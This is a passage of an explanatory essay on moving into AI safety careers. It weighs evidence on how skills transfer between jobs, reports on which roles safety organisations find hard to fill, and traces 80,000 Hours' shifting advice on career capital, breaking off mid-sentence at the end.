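*Transferable skills?* (Groysberg, 2011) reports that women were an exception, and often continued to do well after moving. Groysberg thinks men had relied more on networks inside the bank, while women, who were often shut out of those networks, had learned to rely on their own abilities. Women also seemed to choose new employers more carefully, looking beyond pay to the bank's culture and how it measured performance. Both explanations suggest steps anyone could take, such as keeping up contacts outside their organisation and asking a future employer who else would be on the team.

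The hospital software manager could ask which of her successes depended on an experienced deputy, a good recruiting department or a release system that someone else had built. A safety nonprofit with 12 staff may have none of these. She would be moving alone to an employer with weaker resources, which was the riskiest kind of move in the analyst study.

### Surgeons at two hospitals

Comparing people before and after a move mixes the effect of the move with the effects of time. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals during the same months. Their records covered more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. In a typical quarter, about 30 per cent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. Most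 surgeons were contractors, while the nurses and the rest of the team usually worked for a single hospital.

They measured performance by the share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for how ill each patient was. Surgeons who operate more often tend to have lower death rates. If that came entirely from the surgeon's own skill, operating more at one hospital should lower the surgeon's death rate just as much at another.

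The benefit of a surgeon's recent practice at one hospital did not carry over to others. When a surgeon had recently done more operations at a hospital, by one standard deviation (a typical difference between surgeons), a patient's risk of dying there was 0.34 percentage points lower, which is nearly a fifth of the average predicted risk of 1.8 per cent. The same increase at other hospitals lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, which could easily have been chance.

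Huckman and Pisano give the striking case of a surgeon who lost 0.7 per cent of his patients at the hospital where he did most of his work and 6.8 per cent at another. After they allowed for how ill the patients were, his death rate at the second hospital was still five times as high. The usual effect was much smaller. They estimated that if every surgeon who split their time had worked at only one hospital, about 12 fewer patients a year would have died in Pennsylvania, out of roughly 600.

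Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. Surgeons may work better with a team they know, since experienced surgical teams can operate with little talking. Or a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may be able to demand its best nurses and anaesthetists. To separate the two, they controlled for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, a rough measure of influence. Operations at the same hospital still seemed to help, which suggests that familiarity matters. But it became less certain that they helped more than operations elsewhere, partly because surgeons who did many operations at a hospital also tended to do a large share of its total.

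The surgeons did take some of their ability with them. Those with worse results across all their hospitals in one quarter tended to have worse results in the next, wherever they operated. The study measures how much practice helps, and its findings are consistent with large differences in the skill that surgeons bring to every hospital.

The hospital operations manager with the newsletter has probably built up both advantages at his hospital. He knows which ward manager to ring when staffing falls short, and people return his calls because he controls the equipment budget. At a think tank he would need months to learn whom to ring and would have to earn his influence again.

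### People who move and people who stay

All of this evidence, apart from the study of surgeons, compares people who made different moves, and people rarely move at random. Suppose 100 workers consider changing occupation. Half would earn 10 per cent more and half would earn 20 per cent less. If they all know which half they are in, only the first half will move, and a researcher will find that changing occupation raises pay by 10 per cent. If everyone had to move, average pay would fall by 5 per cent.

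Selection can also make moving look worse than it is. Forsythe (2018) found that people who moved to lower-paid occupations had already been earning less than others in their old occupation. Comparing them with people who stayed would overstate how much the move reduced their pay, because part of the gap existed before they moved.

Studying displaced workers helps because good workers lose their jobs along with bad ones when a factory closes, but workers still differ in which jobs they can get afterwards. Forsythe found the same pattern among displaced workers, with those who had earned little for their occupation more likely to end up in a lower-paid one. Nearly a third of all displaced workers moved to a higher-paid one. Some of the difference between the 12 and 30 per cent losses that Gathmann and Schönberg found could therefore reflect which workers make the long moves.

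Gathmann and Schönberg tried to separate the effect of moving to a distant occupation from differences in who makes such moves. They used variation in local job markets, because workers with many similar jobs nearby are less likely to move to a distant occupation, whatever their ability. Among men who changed firms, experience of similar tasks seemed to matter even more after this correction. Among displaced workers, the corrected results were too uncertain to settle the question.

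Star analysts also chose for themselves whether to change firms. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2009), in *Does individual performance affect entrepreneurial mobility*, found that stars were less likely than other analysts to do so. The stars who did move may have been unhappy or unusually interested in money, and those who brought colleagues may have been unusually good leaders. Someone who brings along two friends because of this research might not get the same benefit.

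### Other reasons for a pay cut

Displaced workers can lose pay without losing any useful skill. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?* lists several possible causes. The old employer may have paid long-serving staff more than they currently produced as a reward for staying, shared unusually high profits with its workers, or had to pay more because of a union. New employers may also suspect that a person who lost a job wasn't very good at it.

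The review's Cleveland Fed version concludes that skills and the match between worker and job matter, but that it can't rule out a large role for the other causes. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) used records from Washington State to test one of those causes, the loss of a generous employer. It found that this explained only 17 per cent of the earnings losses of people displaced in the Great Recession. About 70 per cent of these workers moved to employers that were at least as generous, and they still took large cuts in hourly pay.

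According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, Ljubica Nedelkoska and colleagues found that displaced workers who changed occupation still earned 16.5 per cent less after 15 years than they would have in their old one. This figure probably overstates the loss for most people planning a move into AI safety, because someone who chooses to change occupation, with savings and a job offer, is in a better position than someone whose employer has just closed.

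### Wages in a small nonprofit field

Wages are a particularly poor guide to how useful someone is in AI safety. Becker argues that pay reflects what a worker produces because rival employers bid for the worker. A research nonprofit may compete with only two or three other employers for a given worker, and all of them may depend on the same few donors. Its salaries will depend as much on those donors' budgets, and on how much pay people will give up to do work they believe in, as on anyone's skill.

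Suppose the hospital software manager earns $150,000 and takes a research management job at $100,000. Her pay falls by a third, more than Gathmann and Schönberg's graduate loses by moving to an occupation with very different tasks. But her new tasks could be nearly the same as her old ones, and she could be just as good at them. If she moved to a large AI company instead, her pay might go up. The raise would show that the company is rich and wants managers, but not that she is doing more to make AI safe.

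Even in a competitive market, wages reflect only what customers or donors will pay for. If a safety team prevents a disaster, nearly everyone who benefits will have paid nothing for its work. That work could be worth hundreds of times the team's salaries, or close to nothing if the research leads nowhere, and the salaries would be the same in either case.

The wage studies are still useful for estimating how much of a person's experience is likely to carry over to a different job. But they don't show how much a missing skill matters in AI safety, since no national survey has a category for research managers at AI nonprofits. The German records also end in 2001, long before AI began to change which tasks people do at work. To judge how much her missing skills matter, the hospital software manager would do better to ask safety organisations that have hired managers from ordinary companies what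 those managers struggled with.

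## What employers lack, and how much field knowledge they ask for

Since 2025, several people have asked safety organisations whom they struggle to hire and what newcomers get wrong. Most of these people either run training programmes or want a job in the field, and their findings come mostly from private conversations, a few dozen each. They agree that many posts are hard to fill, but disagree about which ones and about whether a good manager from another field could fill them.

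### The case that generalists are scarcest

Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety careers, makes the boldest claim. It argued in April 2026 that the field now had a greater shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters and chiefs of staff, than of researchers.

Its staff and their co-authors first counted training programmes. They expected about 20 research fellowships to take a total of 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They found only about seven programmes for other kinds of work, including journalism, government and founding organisations, with about 300 places in total.

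Those totals don't show a shortage by themselves. People usually go through several programmes on the way into research, so one person may fill three of the 2,000 places. The same group also estimated that a few thousand people in AI safety do research and a few hundred do everything else, so the programmes train researchers and other staff in roughly the proportions in which organisations already employ them.

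What organisations told them about applicants is better evidence. The organisations said that advertising a research job often brings dozens of qualified applicants. Advertising a non-research job may bring hundreds of applications, but often only zero to five are from people who are competent, committed to the mission and reasonably familiar with AI safety.

This is based on about 30 conversations with senior people over six months, two years of running training programmes, and hiring stories from organisations the group chose not to name. The group considered only non-research jobs that need more knowledge of the field than a BlueDot course provides, which excludes jobs like accounting. Part of the shortage therefore comes from the choice of jobs.

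Kairos's staff also had an interest in the conclusion, because the same post announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists that Kairos was starting with Constellation, a hub for safety researchers in Berkeley. Later in the year, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, to expand its programmes over two years. The funding suggests that Coefficient Giving shares Kairos's view, but it isn't an independent check, because Coefficient Giving had also helped to shape the strategy. Kairos's staff claimed only that organisations find generalists harder to get than researchers, not that a generalist does more good.

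### Senior people and security specialists

Two people trying to enter the field had nearly finished writing about the same question when they came across the April post. They approached about 20 organisations and based their first findings on seven interviews and one written answer, mostly from people working on fieldbuilding or governance. They too heard that suitable generalists were hard to find, but one small research organisation said this wasn't among its main problems, because it had recently filled its operations post through a referral. Such an organisation might not notice a shortage until someone resigned.

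The interviewees described plenty of motivated beginners, but they were short of people with years of experience in operations, management or government, especially people who knew how institutions outside the field work.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed roughly three years of publications about hiring in the field and came to a similar view. Senior operations staff are especially scarce because employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, and mostly find people who are one or the other. Not having a head of operations can also hold up research, since somebody has to build the systems that let an organisation take on more scientists.

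But Zurek also found shortages among researchers. Fellowships produce many junior researchers, who need supervision. Teichman, who interviewed employers for MATS in late 2025, thinks supervision is the main limit on technical organisations. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations turn away promising people and wait for those who can work almost independently.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do, has 35 staff and offers up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but couldn't find the people.

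Auditing may soon need many more people with similar skills. Some lawmakers want independent bodies to check AI companies regularly, and a proposal in Massachusetts would let auditors see models before release and question the companies. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people are qualified to staff such bodies and that training more could take longer than many expect.

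Other shortages are narrower. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world decide on grants for AI safety, and found very few programmes that train people in AI security, despite strong demand. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that the 38 leaders of safety organisations 80,000 Hours surveyed had trouble finding excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

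The claim that generalists are scarcer than researchers is most believable for junior applicants. Almost every kind of employer seems to be short of senior people, and nobody has good enough data to rank the shortages. The sources also aren't very independent of each other. Zurek relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, particularly MATS, and got comments on the draft from people at Kairos and MATS and from the two job-seekers. Zurek had been in the field for four months and found almost no recent public information about what governance organisations need. A better study would sample organisations and record how long each vacancy stayed open and how many applicants could have done the job.

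### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up to the job-seekers' study, added 25 interviews over the summer, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with employers and recruiters. It describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, while other posts stayed empty for months.

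Sorting applications is part of the trouble. Interviewees and an earlier article gave times between 30 seconds and five minutes per candidate, so 670 applications would take about 6 to 56 hours. AI has also made sorting less reliable. Some candidates sent CVs that matched the advertisement perfectly but couldn't discuss their own experience when a recruiter phoned.

Employers therefore rely on people they trust. Teichman's interviewees learned more about candidates from working with them, or from colleagues who had, than from credentials, interviews or publications. This makes sense for each employer, but it puts the hospital software manager at a disadvantage because nobody in AI safety has seen her run anything.

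One recruiter in the summer interviews regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage, far more than the zero to five in the April post. Both figures could be accurate, because looking good on paper is an easier test. At another organisation, people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and thinking independently.

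In a reply to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), a reader who works in communications objected to the idea of a generalist shortage. The reader wrote that if employers were really so short of generalists, people wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job. The reader added that employers should at least say they need highly skilled generalists.

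Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that this is hard to put in an advertisement. The word "senior" puts off talented young people. Asking for someone who has done nearly the same job before excludes many who could do it. Asking friends for names works, but only finds people his friends know.

The reader's objection seems right. Seven of the professionals interviewed over the summer found employers very cautious, and some accounts describe organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. If those accounts are accurate, employers can be short of applicants who meet their standard even when many others fall just below it. People who hear of a shortage therefore have a reason to apply, but they learn little about their own chances.

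### What has changed since April

The gap may already be closing at the junior level. Kairos reports that MATS has started a track for founders and fieldbuilders, that other new programmes have followed, and that more people are moving from research into generalist work. Interest in research has grown too. SPAR, a large research training programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

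The Generator Residency, which trains generalists, accepted 27 of about 1,500 applicants, or under 2 per cent. Zurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent, so generalist training is no easier to get into.

Residents described their projects in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. One worked as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and recruited staff. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field, found that new managers typically get no training, and started a series of workshops for them. Two others organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety.

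Some of the projects became programmes that other people can join. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists M3, which is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Both address shortages that Zurek described.

There are no figures yet on how many residents found jobs. The organisers hoped to place most of those looking for work within a year of the programme's end, so the full results won't be known before late August 2027. Kairos counted about 80 people from its older programmes who went on to full-time jobs at core safety organisations. It believes many of them would not have done so without its help, but admits this is hard to establish.

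### Weeks or months to learn the field

The hospital software manager's chances depend heavily on how long it takes to learn about AI safety, and people who hire for these jobs give very different estimates.

In the April post, Kairos's staff and their co-authors thought organisations could usually fill operations roles in finance, law and human resources with good professionals who knew nothing about AI safety, but that people in programme management and similar roles needed their own detailed understanding of the field. One of them explained in the comments that a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and people without that understanding tend to make the wrong ones. Newcomers often start with badly mistaken ideas about what matters most. Correcting those ideas can take months, and some people never do, so hiring newcomers is an expensive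 risk.

Someone who does this kind of work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects disagreed. They wrote that a really good manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, while management is much harder to teach. Another reader gave the example of a manager overseeing a new training course, who hires an expert to write the content and looks after the schedule, staff, budget and quality.

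Several of the people interviewed in the spring agreed. They thought an able senior professional could pick up a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgement and outside contacts take years or decades to build. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. But interviewees disagreed about research managers. Some thought even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research.

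A reader who had run a small AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand doubted the estimate of weeks, unless the newcomer got a lot of individual mentoring. The reader also worried that, while an accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, a manager who never understands the organisation's strategy can't safely be promoted.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. Suppose the hospital software manager runs a research fellowship. In her first month she finds a venue, moves a deadline and deals with a mentor who doesn't answer emails, all of which she does well without knowing much about AI. Then a donor offers to pay for 20 more places, and someone has to choose between training more beginners in interpretability and starting a course for government staff. A good choice depends on which programmes already exist, which people employers can't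 find and which kinds of research seem worth expanding.

At an organisation with 200 staff, the director and a strategy team would probably make that choice and she would carry it out. At one with six staff, she might have to make it herself within days. The think-tank manager could therefore be right about her first month, and Kairos's staff could be right about the donor's offer. This fits Zurek's rule of thumb that small organisations want some familiarity with the field for almost every operations job, while larger ones have many jobs, such as those in finance, that don't need it.

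People also mean different things by "knowing the field". The communications worker who replied to Marais distinguished understanding the work (context) from believing in it (alignment). They understood their employer's product well but didn't think much of it, and would probably leave for a better job. Committed people may stay longer and need less supervision, but they can't work out which course to fund from commitment alone.

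Employers may confuse commitment to AI safety with familiarity with the field. Five people involved in hiring told the summer interviewers that their questions about values really tested whether candidates had been to the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. Such questions could favour people who have socialised in the field for years over newcomers who care deeply about AI risk.

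The 80,000 Hours survey suggests that many employers ask for less. Barnes reports that several of the 38 leaders said a BlueDot course or a fellowship can provide enough context for people who are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience. They made an exception for technical research. The April post was about jobs for which a BlueDot course isn't enough, so the two accounts may differ mainly because they describe different jobs.

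Nobody has tested any of these estimates. Someone could compare managers from inside and outside the field after a year in similar jobs, but so far both sides rely on the hires they remember, and employers who reject outsiders never find out how those candidates would have done. Two or three weeks seems too short for a job with a lot of independent judgement, given how long even star analysts took to recover after changing banks. But a newcomer doesn't need that judgement on the first day if an experienced colleague can check the larger decisions. Small organisations often have no such colleague to spare. Some of the demand for context probably comes from a shortage of people to supervise those who are still learning it.

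The hospital software manager could therefore reasonably apply to larger organisations, where she would have someone above her to learn from, or she could first learn enough to need less help at a small one.

### What the advertisements ask for

Requirements also vary by type of employer. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* gives separate figures for four types. A job can carry more than one tag, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

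| Employer | Postings | Most common skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The jobs board lists jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good, so the high figure for security partly reflects the charity's priorities. More than half of the postings from public bodies came from one employer, the UK's AI Security Institute, which wanted software engineers far more often than other public bodies did. Advertisements show what employers asked for but not how many people could have done the work.

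Management was the most common tag for leadership jobs, at 52 per cent, followed by operations and policy. Only 9 per cent had the research tag, though the tags leave out secondary skills.

#### Technical research

80,000 Hours gives practical tests for people who want to run experiments. Google DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would have interviewed anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

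These tests are now less informative, because AI agents can do much of the coding. Employers told Teichman that they wanted people who could navigate a large codebase written by others, work with several teams, and judge how carefully to write code depending on whether it may be needed for a week or for years. Above all they wanted research taste, which means picking promising questions, keeping projects to a sensible size and knowing what to do next without asking.

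Theoretical research requires different skills. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on mathematical approaches, was open to people who had never done research. It looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, experience with proofs or algorithms, and evidence that applicants had thought hard about how to make AI systems do what people intend.

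Research leads face the highest formal requirements. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority have doctorates. To get into one of the top 20 machine learning programmes, applicants probably need to be first author of a workshop paper and at least third author of a paper at a major conference.

#### Security

The skills employers want alongside security depend on the type of employer. AI companies also asked for software engineering in 41 per cent of their security postings and for research in only 17 per cent. Universities asked for research in 71 per cent of theirs. Someone who builds secure systems for a bank is therefore suited to AI companies, while someone who publishes on new kinds of attack has more to offer a university. Zurek adds that regulators and other public bodies need some security expertise.

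#### Policy

Teichman's interviewees said that technically strong candidates for policy jobs often don't know how government works and couldn't explain which agencies exist, what regulators can do, or how Congress's role differs from the executive's. Some of this can be learned from books, but learning when to raise an issue, or how to work with officials who disagree with you, takes experience, and interviewees recommended internships and mentors inside government. They also wanted people who could accept partial success and put up with frustrating procedures.

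The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey suggested that one to three years of general policy work is plenty of experience. That could include legal work, building relationships and responding to public consultations.

Zurek lists some less flexible requirements. Jobs in American policy usually require living in Washington at least part of the time, and jobs in European Union policy usually require living in Brussels. Some public posts require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. It makes sense to check these requirements first, since reading about AI won't help meet them.

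### Four ways of trying to get in

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching a video about a scenario in which it goes badly wrong. She took an introductory course on effective altruism and began volunteering for two AI safety organisations. She interviewed users and redesigned the events page for one, and redesigned and rebuilt the whole website and set up a database of signatures for the other. Two career advice services told her the field needed her skills, and people at a conference in London agreed.

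By June 2026, after about six months, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract in the field. Freelancing had let her treat her paid work as a side project, but she doubted that many people would get as far as she had. People had repeatedly told her to write in public, which she thought was a poor use of time for someone who doesn't want a job in communications. West largely agreed, and said people should show that they are good at the work they want to be hired for. Marais now has two websites that do this.

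Zurek had more support. After organising effective altruism groups, Zurek joined the Astra Fellowship in January 2026 and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on fieldbuilding full time for six months with a mentor. The review of hiring and the count of job postings both came out of the fellowship. Zurek can't imagine becoming a fieldbuilder from outside the AI safety community without a similar opportunity. The fieldbuilding track had only two places that round, and the Generator Residency has since replaced it.

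Seniority doesn't always make entry easier. One experienced professional told the summer interviewers that applying to manage a small team took eight months and eight stages, including two tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Seven of the professionals interviewed had come to feel they couldn't keep trying, and five had started their own projects. But most of them had come forward after reading an article about how hard it is to get in, so the interviews probably overrepresent frustrated people.

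Kairos now thinks that the most promising people in its programmes begin doing useful work within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. This group is roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of the student organisers Kairos supports. Most are early in their careers, and some left university or a well-paid job to move faster, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly a mid-career manager with a mortgage could begin useful work.

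Joping Chai's move may be a better one. Chai worked for a consulting firm's technology arm, an online retailer and Singapore's Public Service Division, then became people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the page for a panel on which Chai spoke, says Chai came from outside the AI safety community, but that most people still get in through referrals and familiarity with the field. Looking after staff is close to the work for which even Kairos would hire an outsider. The hospital software manager could first take a job like Chai's and learn there what a research manager needs to know.

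## Choosing a first job: general training or work inside the field

A graduate who wants to work on AI safety could train elsewhere first, as Chai did, or apply to safety organisations straight away and learn on the job. 80,000 Hours has changed its advice on this choice more than once and has published its reasons, along with a list of its mistakes.

### The case for flexibility in 2016

In its 2016 guide, 80,000 Hours described Kate (not her real name), who went straight from university to a nonprofit because she wanted to make a difference. She soon found that she couldn't advance much further there, so she spent several years in the corporate sector. Leaders of effective nonprofits told 80,000 Hours that people usually advance faster in companies, which train them better, and that they themselves hired from companies.

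The charity concluded that people should invest in themselves early, even if they do less good at first. It also thought their career capital should be flexible, meaning useful in many jobs. Marketing and management skills are flexible, while expertise in Kenyan microfinance is not. The charity thought flexibility was important because jobs disappear, people's interests change more than they expect, and the most urgent problems change too.

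For graduates who were especially unsure what to do, 80,000 Hours recommended technology companies, small fast-growing companies, professional services firms such as Deloitte, and management consultancies. Its *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)* praised consulting as career capital that "keeps your options open". *Our advice in three minutes*, an early summary for newcomers, reported that the charity's emphasis on flexibility led many of the people it advised to consider consulting more strongly.

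The 2016 advice was more careful than many readers remembered. The charity said people with a clearer long-term aim could probably find something better than consulting, and it listed top nonprofits such as GiveWell among good first jobs.

### Second thoughts, and an old page

According to *Our mistakes*, the charity 80,000 Hours thought by the end of 2017 that it had been wrong to put so much emphasis on flexibility and to list consulting at the top of a ranking of careers. Some of its keenest readers were focusing on consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups, which it thought were rarely the best first jobs for people who wanted to work on its top problems.

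80,000 Hours planned to publish a correction in January 2018, but it had only about one full-time person working on written content and didn't finish the article that year. The old chapter stayed online. One reader complained on the EA Forum that newcomers would learn from the guide to build broad skills and would probably never open the annual report that gave the opposite advice. The reader accepted that the charity could change its mind, but thought it shouldn't blame readers for misunderstanding. 80,000 Hours agreed that the old chapter misrepresented its views, added a note at the top, and said it should have done so a year earlier. Even so, in 2023 it was still hosting a lightly edited copy of the 2016 book, whose table of contents listed "Not building flexible career capital" as a mistake.

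### Consulting compared with a good nonprofit

Todd (2019) finally explained the new view in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*. He thought people with an offer from a top consultancy had at least a 65 per cent chance of finding something better if they searched more widely. They might find a research job at a think tank, a place on a graduate course in economics or machine learning, or a non-technical job at an AI company.

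Todd compared strategy consulting, which he considered the best of the prestigious corporate jobs for career capital, with a job at a good nonprofit working on one of the charity's priority problems. He chose nonprofits because people often think they offer the worst career capital of the direct routes, so if they compared well with consulting, the other routes probably would too.

| | Strategy consultancy | Good nonprofit |
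|---|---|---|
| Connections | Able colleagues, and former colleagues in many industries | Experts, mentors and future collaborators on the problem |
| Knowledge | Whatever the clients do, such as running sewage companies | The problem itself |
| Skills | Communication, problem-solving and professional habits, with formal training | Often some early management, though the quality of mentoring varies |
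| Savings | Much higher pay, but people often save less than they hoped | Lower pay |
| Credentials | A widely recognised sign of ability and hard work | Evidence of relevant knowledge and motivation, which employers in the field often value more |
| Personal fit | Suits people who do well in a structured, competitive job | Often more motivating for people who care about the problem |

Todd concluded that consulting had a clear advantage only in savings, and that its advantage in skills was smaller than many people expected. Despite their title, management consultants rarely manage anyone in their first few years, while junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers. Consultants also learn to improve the systems of very large organisations, but most of the organisations Todd recommended had fewer than 50 staff and needed people to set up systems from scratch. In Lazear's terms,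 consultants learn useful skills in the wrong proportions for a small nonprofit.

The result depends heavily on the nonprofit being good. Todd still believed that prestigious corporate jobs often build better career capital than typical nonprofit jobs. He also thought consulting could be the best choice for some people, including those who needed to earn a lot and practical people heading for operations or government who couldn't find a good direct route.

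### Why the charity changed its mind

Todd gave several reasons for valuing flexibility less than before. The charity had become more confident about which problems mattered most, so it saw less need to prepare for a change of cause. It had also realised that other routes offer good fallback options. Someone with a graduate degree in economics has many other options if research doesn't work out, and someone in policy can switch to another subject. Finally, the charity had become less keen on earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate), so it saw less value in keeping that option open.

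Confidence about the problem still leaves the choice of role open, so flexibility keeps some of its value.

Todd also relied on careers the charity had followed for up to seven years. Some people it had advised had taken prestigious corporate jobs and then returned to work on its priority problems. He thought most of them had not gained obviously more useful skills or reached senior positions sooner than people who had worked on those problems throughout. Lewis Bollard, for example, spent a year at the consultancy Bain and later worked on animal welfare at Open Philanthropy. Bollard thought he had mainly learned about particular business sectors, though he thought consulting could help people who wanted to manage nonprofits.

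Todd's comparison is weak evidence. He didn't say how many people he compared, they had chosen their own jobs, and their adviser judged the results without a control group. Those who went into consulting may have been less sure what they wanted, which could have slowed them down in any job. The comparison leaves out consultants who never came back, which makes consulting look better. But it may also leave out people like Kate, who start at a nonprofit and get stuck, which would make nonprofits look better.

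The charity's judgement of what would have happened otherwise was also open to doubt. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at its largest funder, followed up with some of the people whose careers it claimed to have changed most, and some gave it much less credit than it had given itself. According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra estimated that its 2018 evaluation had overstated by a factor of two its effect on the career changes it tracked.

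Todd concluded that it wasn't clear whether the corporate jobs had left people better or worse off. But if both groups reached similar positions at similar times, the people who had worked on the problem throughout had also done several years of useful work. How much that work matters depends on how useful new graduates are.

### Ngo and the example of Jason Matheny

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, guessed in *The career and the community* (2019) that new graduates take between six months and two years to contribute more than they cost in salary and supervision. He thought most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, and that the movement overrated its own organisations as first employers. He also thought people who worked elsewhere first and later returned might be over ten times as valuable as they would have been as new graduates,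 though he was very unsure of this.

Ngo marked several of his assumptions as unproven. One was that the most important skills transfer well, so someone who has led one team can lead most other teams. Another was that people's influence often comes from their networks, credentials and reputation rather than mainly from their skills. His example was Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Ngo was excited about CSET largely because Matheny and his team had excellent contacts and credentials and knew how American politics worked.

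An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that these contacts and credentials were so valuable because they were in national security, intelligence, American policy and emerging technology. Years at a consultancy or a corporate law firm would also have given Matheny prestige and an impressive network, but he couldn't have used them to found CSET.

The reply seems right about Matheny, but his career also supports part of Ngo's argument, because people build that kind of network mostly in government, not at effective altruist organisations. Ngo answered that he had never thought consulting was ideal and agreed that a top think tank was a great place to start. But few jobs are as good in so many ways, and they are hard for new graduates to get, so most graduates have to give up either some breadth or some relevance.

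Ngo also worried that the movement had steered people too strongly towards whichever jobs seemed most important at the time. Politics, for example, had become a recommended path only in the previous few years, and people who would have done well in it might already have chosen other paths. The charity had turned against its own advice on consulting within two years of publishing it, which supports this worry. But Ngo also recognised that people might keep building career capital and never use it.

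### Breadth and relevance

Matheny's example shows why it helps to separate breadth from relevance. Breadth is the number of jobs in which a skill, contact or credential is useful. Relevance is how much it helps with the problem someone wants to work on.

A strategy consultancy offers broad training, but usually little that is relevant to AI safety. Running events for a small fieldbuilding group is highly relevant, but the contacts and knowledge gained are much less useful elsewhere. A master's degree in machine learning offers both breadth and relevance, since safety teams and ordinary companies want people with that training. A literature doctorate offers little of either. A graduate who compares only "general" jobs with "AI safety" jobs could easily overlook the machine learning degree, or a job in a government technology department.

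The two qualities can also change at different speeds. If the graduate decides to work on pandemics instead, the fieldbuilding job immediately loses most of its relevance, but the ability to organise a large event remains just as useful.

### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours has since partly returned to its earlier view. In *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, an episode based on its 2023 guide, it told listeners to be careful with charity jobs and recommended growing organisations, certain graduate degrees and concrete skills such as information security. By February 2024, it thought many readers were neglecting career capital to have an impact right away, and that most young people should put career capital first. This advice is compatible with Todd's 2019 article, which was mainly about which kind of career capital to build.

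In a chapter published in May 2026, Todd retells Kate's story but also warns against the opposite mistake of spending years collecting general credentials when something useful was possible much sooner. He advises asking people a few steps ahead what would get you into the field fastest.

Daniel Ziegler did this when he wanted to work on AI safety and already knew how to program. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, for advice. He and a housemate spent six weeks reading 20 to 30 important papers and programming the main algorithms, and Ziegler got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years before she joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy. In under two years, she was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19. The charity picked both as success stories, and Ziegler applied when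 far fewer people wanted such jobs.

80,000 Hours values transferable skills, but it also favours specialist skills that take a long time to learn, because employers can't quickly find more workers who have them. Electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37 per cent more than the national average. An electrician who specialises in data centres has both kinds of skill, a broad trade and a scarce specialism.

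80,000 Hours says many people it advised learned a lot at big-name firms and later moved into more meaningful work. But it thinks small, growing organisations are often better, partly because they offer more chances of promotion. In its example, an organisation has one manager for every five junior staff, and managers stay nine years while juniors stay three. If the organisation isn't growing, a third of a management post opens during a junior's three years, which gives each of the five about a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If it doubles in size every three years, growth adds one more post, and the charity adds another quarter of a post for the chance that the manager moves up too. That makes 1.58 posts for five people, or nearly a one in three chance each.

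The calculation assumes that the organisation fills these posts from its own staff. A safety nonprofit that insists on experienced managers may double in size without promoting anyone. It may also run out of money. The charity warns that small nonprofits are more likely to be badly run than small companies, because a nonprofit can keep going as long as it has a good story for donors.

### Comparing two offers

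Suppose a graduate has an offer from a large consultancy and another from an AI safety nonprofit with 15 staff. She hopes to be running training programmes in five years. These questions would help her compare the two jobs:

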